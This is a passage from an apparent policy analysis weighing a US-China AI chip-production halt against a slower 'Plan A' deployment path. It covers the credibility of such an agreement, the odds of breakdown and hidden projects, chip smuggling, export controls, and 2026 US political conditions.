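Whether the agreement can hold also depends on how dangerous both governments think a race would be. If they thought it carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather let a cheating rival go ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart it would not be believable at first. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk, the threat would be believable from the beginning, but the agreement would be worth so little that it could barely start.

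The two countries also have to agree on who gets what. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Gan's numbers support this worry. If the leader expects 60% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement holds only until month 2.9.

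A hardware halt would offer both sides less in return than Plan A's slowdown. Under Plan A, economic growth still roughly doubles every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox. A country would agree to give up new chips as well only if it feared superintelligence more or received something else it wanted.

### Breakdown and hidden projects

One member of the Plan A team estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly in its first ten years. Another member's median estimate is that a well-run secret Chinese project could use about 0.5% of the world's compute. A third expects that a secret American project could use a similar share, and estimates about a 20% chance that a hidden project would overtake the deal's members or come close enough to force them to respond.

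The first two estimates come from detailed supplements to the plan. The 20% is an overall personal judgement, which allows for the possibility that neither government tries to cheat on a large scale. If breakdown and overtaking were independent, the deal would have a 40% chance of avoiding both for ten years. But they probably overlap, because the discovery of a hidden project could end the deal. The chance may therefore be closer to 50%.

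The team thinks hidden projects would be slow mainly because they would have so few chips. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research. The hidden project has about 500,000, or one for every 200 used for open research. The main danger is that it could use other people's discoveries. The team member who gave the 20% figure thinks hidden projects could use about 38% of everyone else's progress if all research were published. Sealing researchers and auditors inside secure sites would lower this to about 7%.

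A country could plausibly hide half a million chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports alone point to nearly 300,000. The median is about 4% of all the AI compute sold by early 2026, so even if inspectors found every other chip, they would have to find about 98% of the smuggled ones to meet Krueger's standard of finding 99.9% of chips. A cooperative Chinese government could locate many of them, but one planning to cheat would find them useful because their paperwork is already false or missing.

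Longer agreements are more likely to break down. If the yearly risk is constant, a 50% chance of breakdown over ten years means about 6.7% a year and 88% over 30 years. The team member who compared the two risks considers this a reason to prefer Plan A to an indefinite shutdown. That would follow if the two failures were equally dangerous, but a broken chip halt would leave far less hardware for a race than a broken Plan A. The yearly risk might also fall as inspectors gain experience and governments come to rely on the agreement.

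The same estimates are a problem for fast deployment if it relies on a late international pause. Even a one-year pause would have about a 7% chance of breaking down at this rate, and governments would have had no practice enforcing it.

### Does chip policy matter?

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that chip controls come too late if advanced AI is near, and that if it is far off, the countries that make the best use of AI will gain more than those that make the chips. It compares chips to oil, which did more for the countries that built industries with it than for those that pumped it.

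The second half of this argument is about winning an economic race. A hardware halt is supposed to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, so it doesn't matter who would have profited most. The first half is a better objection. A reply below the essay estimated that controls on chips imposed in 2025 would affect Chinese models by 2027, while controls on chipmaking equipment would take until about 2030. With the same delay, equipment controls adopted at the start of 2027 would affect Chinese models around 2032, several years after Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder.

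Controls on finished chips take effect much sooner because most of the world's AI compute is new. They are also practical because advanced chips, unlike oil, come from only a few suppliers. *The Closing Window* considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, and notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

China is trying to end this dependence. One reply to the essay cited a forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. China has not yet acquired an EUV machine, and the replies expected the shortage to last at least another five years. After this exchange, the essay's author accepted that export controls probably matter but remained unsure about production policy.

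The concentration of the supply chain is a strong reply for the next several years, which matter most if current forecasts are right. The reply weakens with time, especially if governments keep using the supply chain against China without offering China a place in an agreement.

### The political position in late 2026

American export controls help both policies. They slow the main rival, which gives American companies more room to pause late, and they create records and inspectors that a chip halt would need. But they encourage China to build factories that a future halt would not cover. The United States loosened its controls on AI chips in late 2025, yet Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April that, according to the commerce secretary, China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Beijing appeared to be supporting domestic chipmakers even if that meant shortages.

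In June 2026, the Commerce Department also used export controls on AI models themselves, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). This makes careful deployment more credible, because the government can force a withdrawal again. It doesn't show that officials would accept the much larger cost of stopping chip production.

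The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but they are far from an agreement on chips. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, though no written statement included it. For now the talks mostly help careful deployment, because an incident channel is useful while both countries keep building. A halt would need inspections, and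 neither government has announced any.

The White House accord also favours deployment. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The commitments are voluntary and do not limit chips or training. They could still make a later pause easier, because auditors who already know a company's systems could check whether it had stopped.

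Local politics leans towards a hardware halt. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 data-centre measures in November, 21 of them in Ohio, where a poll found that 71% of residents favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Several Ohio towns banned data centres entirely, and four banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a site within that limit could still run about 18,000 of them. The votes make it easier for politicians to support restrictions on hardware, but they apply only in the places that held them.

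Americans also want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to their neighbourhoods. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. This helps a hardware halt more than rapid deployment, although it also supports the slow final stage that careful deployment requires. Krueger, who campaigns for a pause, cites polling in which most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, supported American companies pausing alone until Congress acts. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a pause could last about a year before China caught up. It would therefore have to lead to an international agreement within that time.
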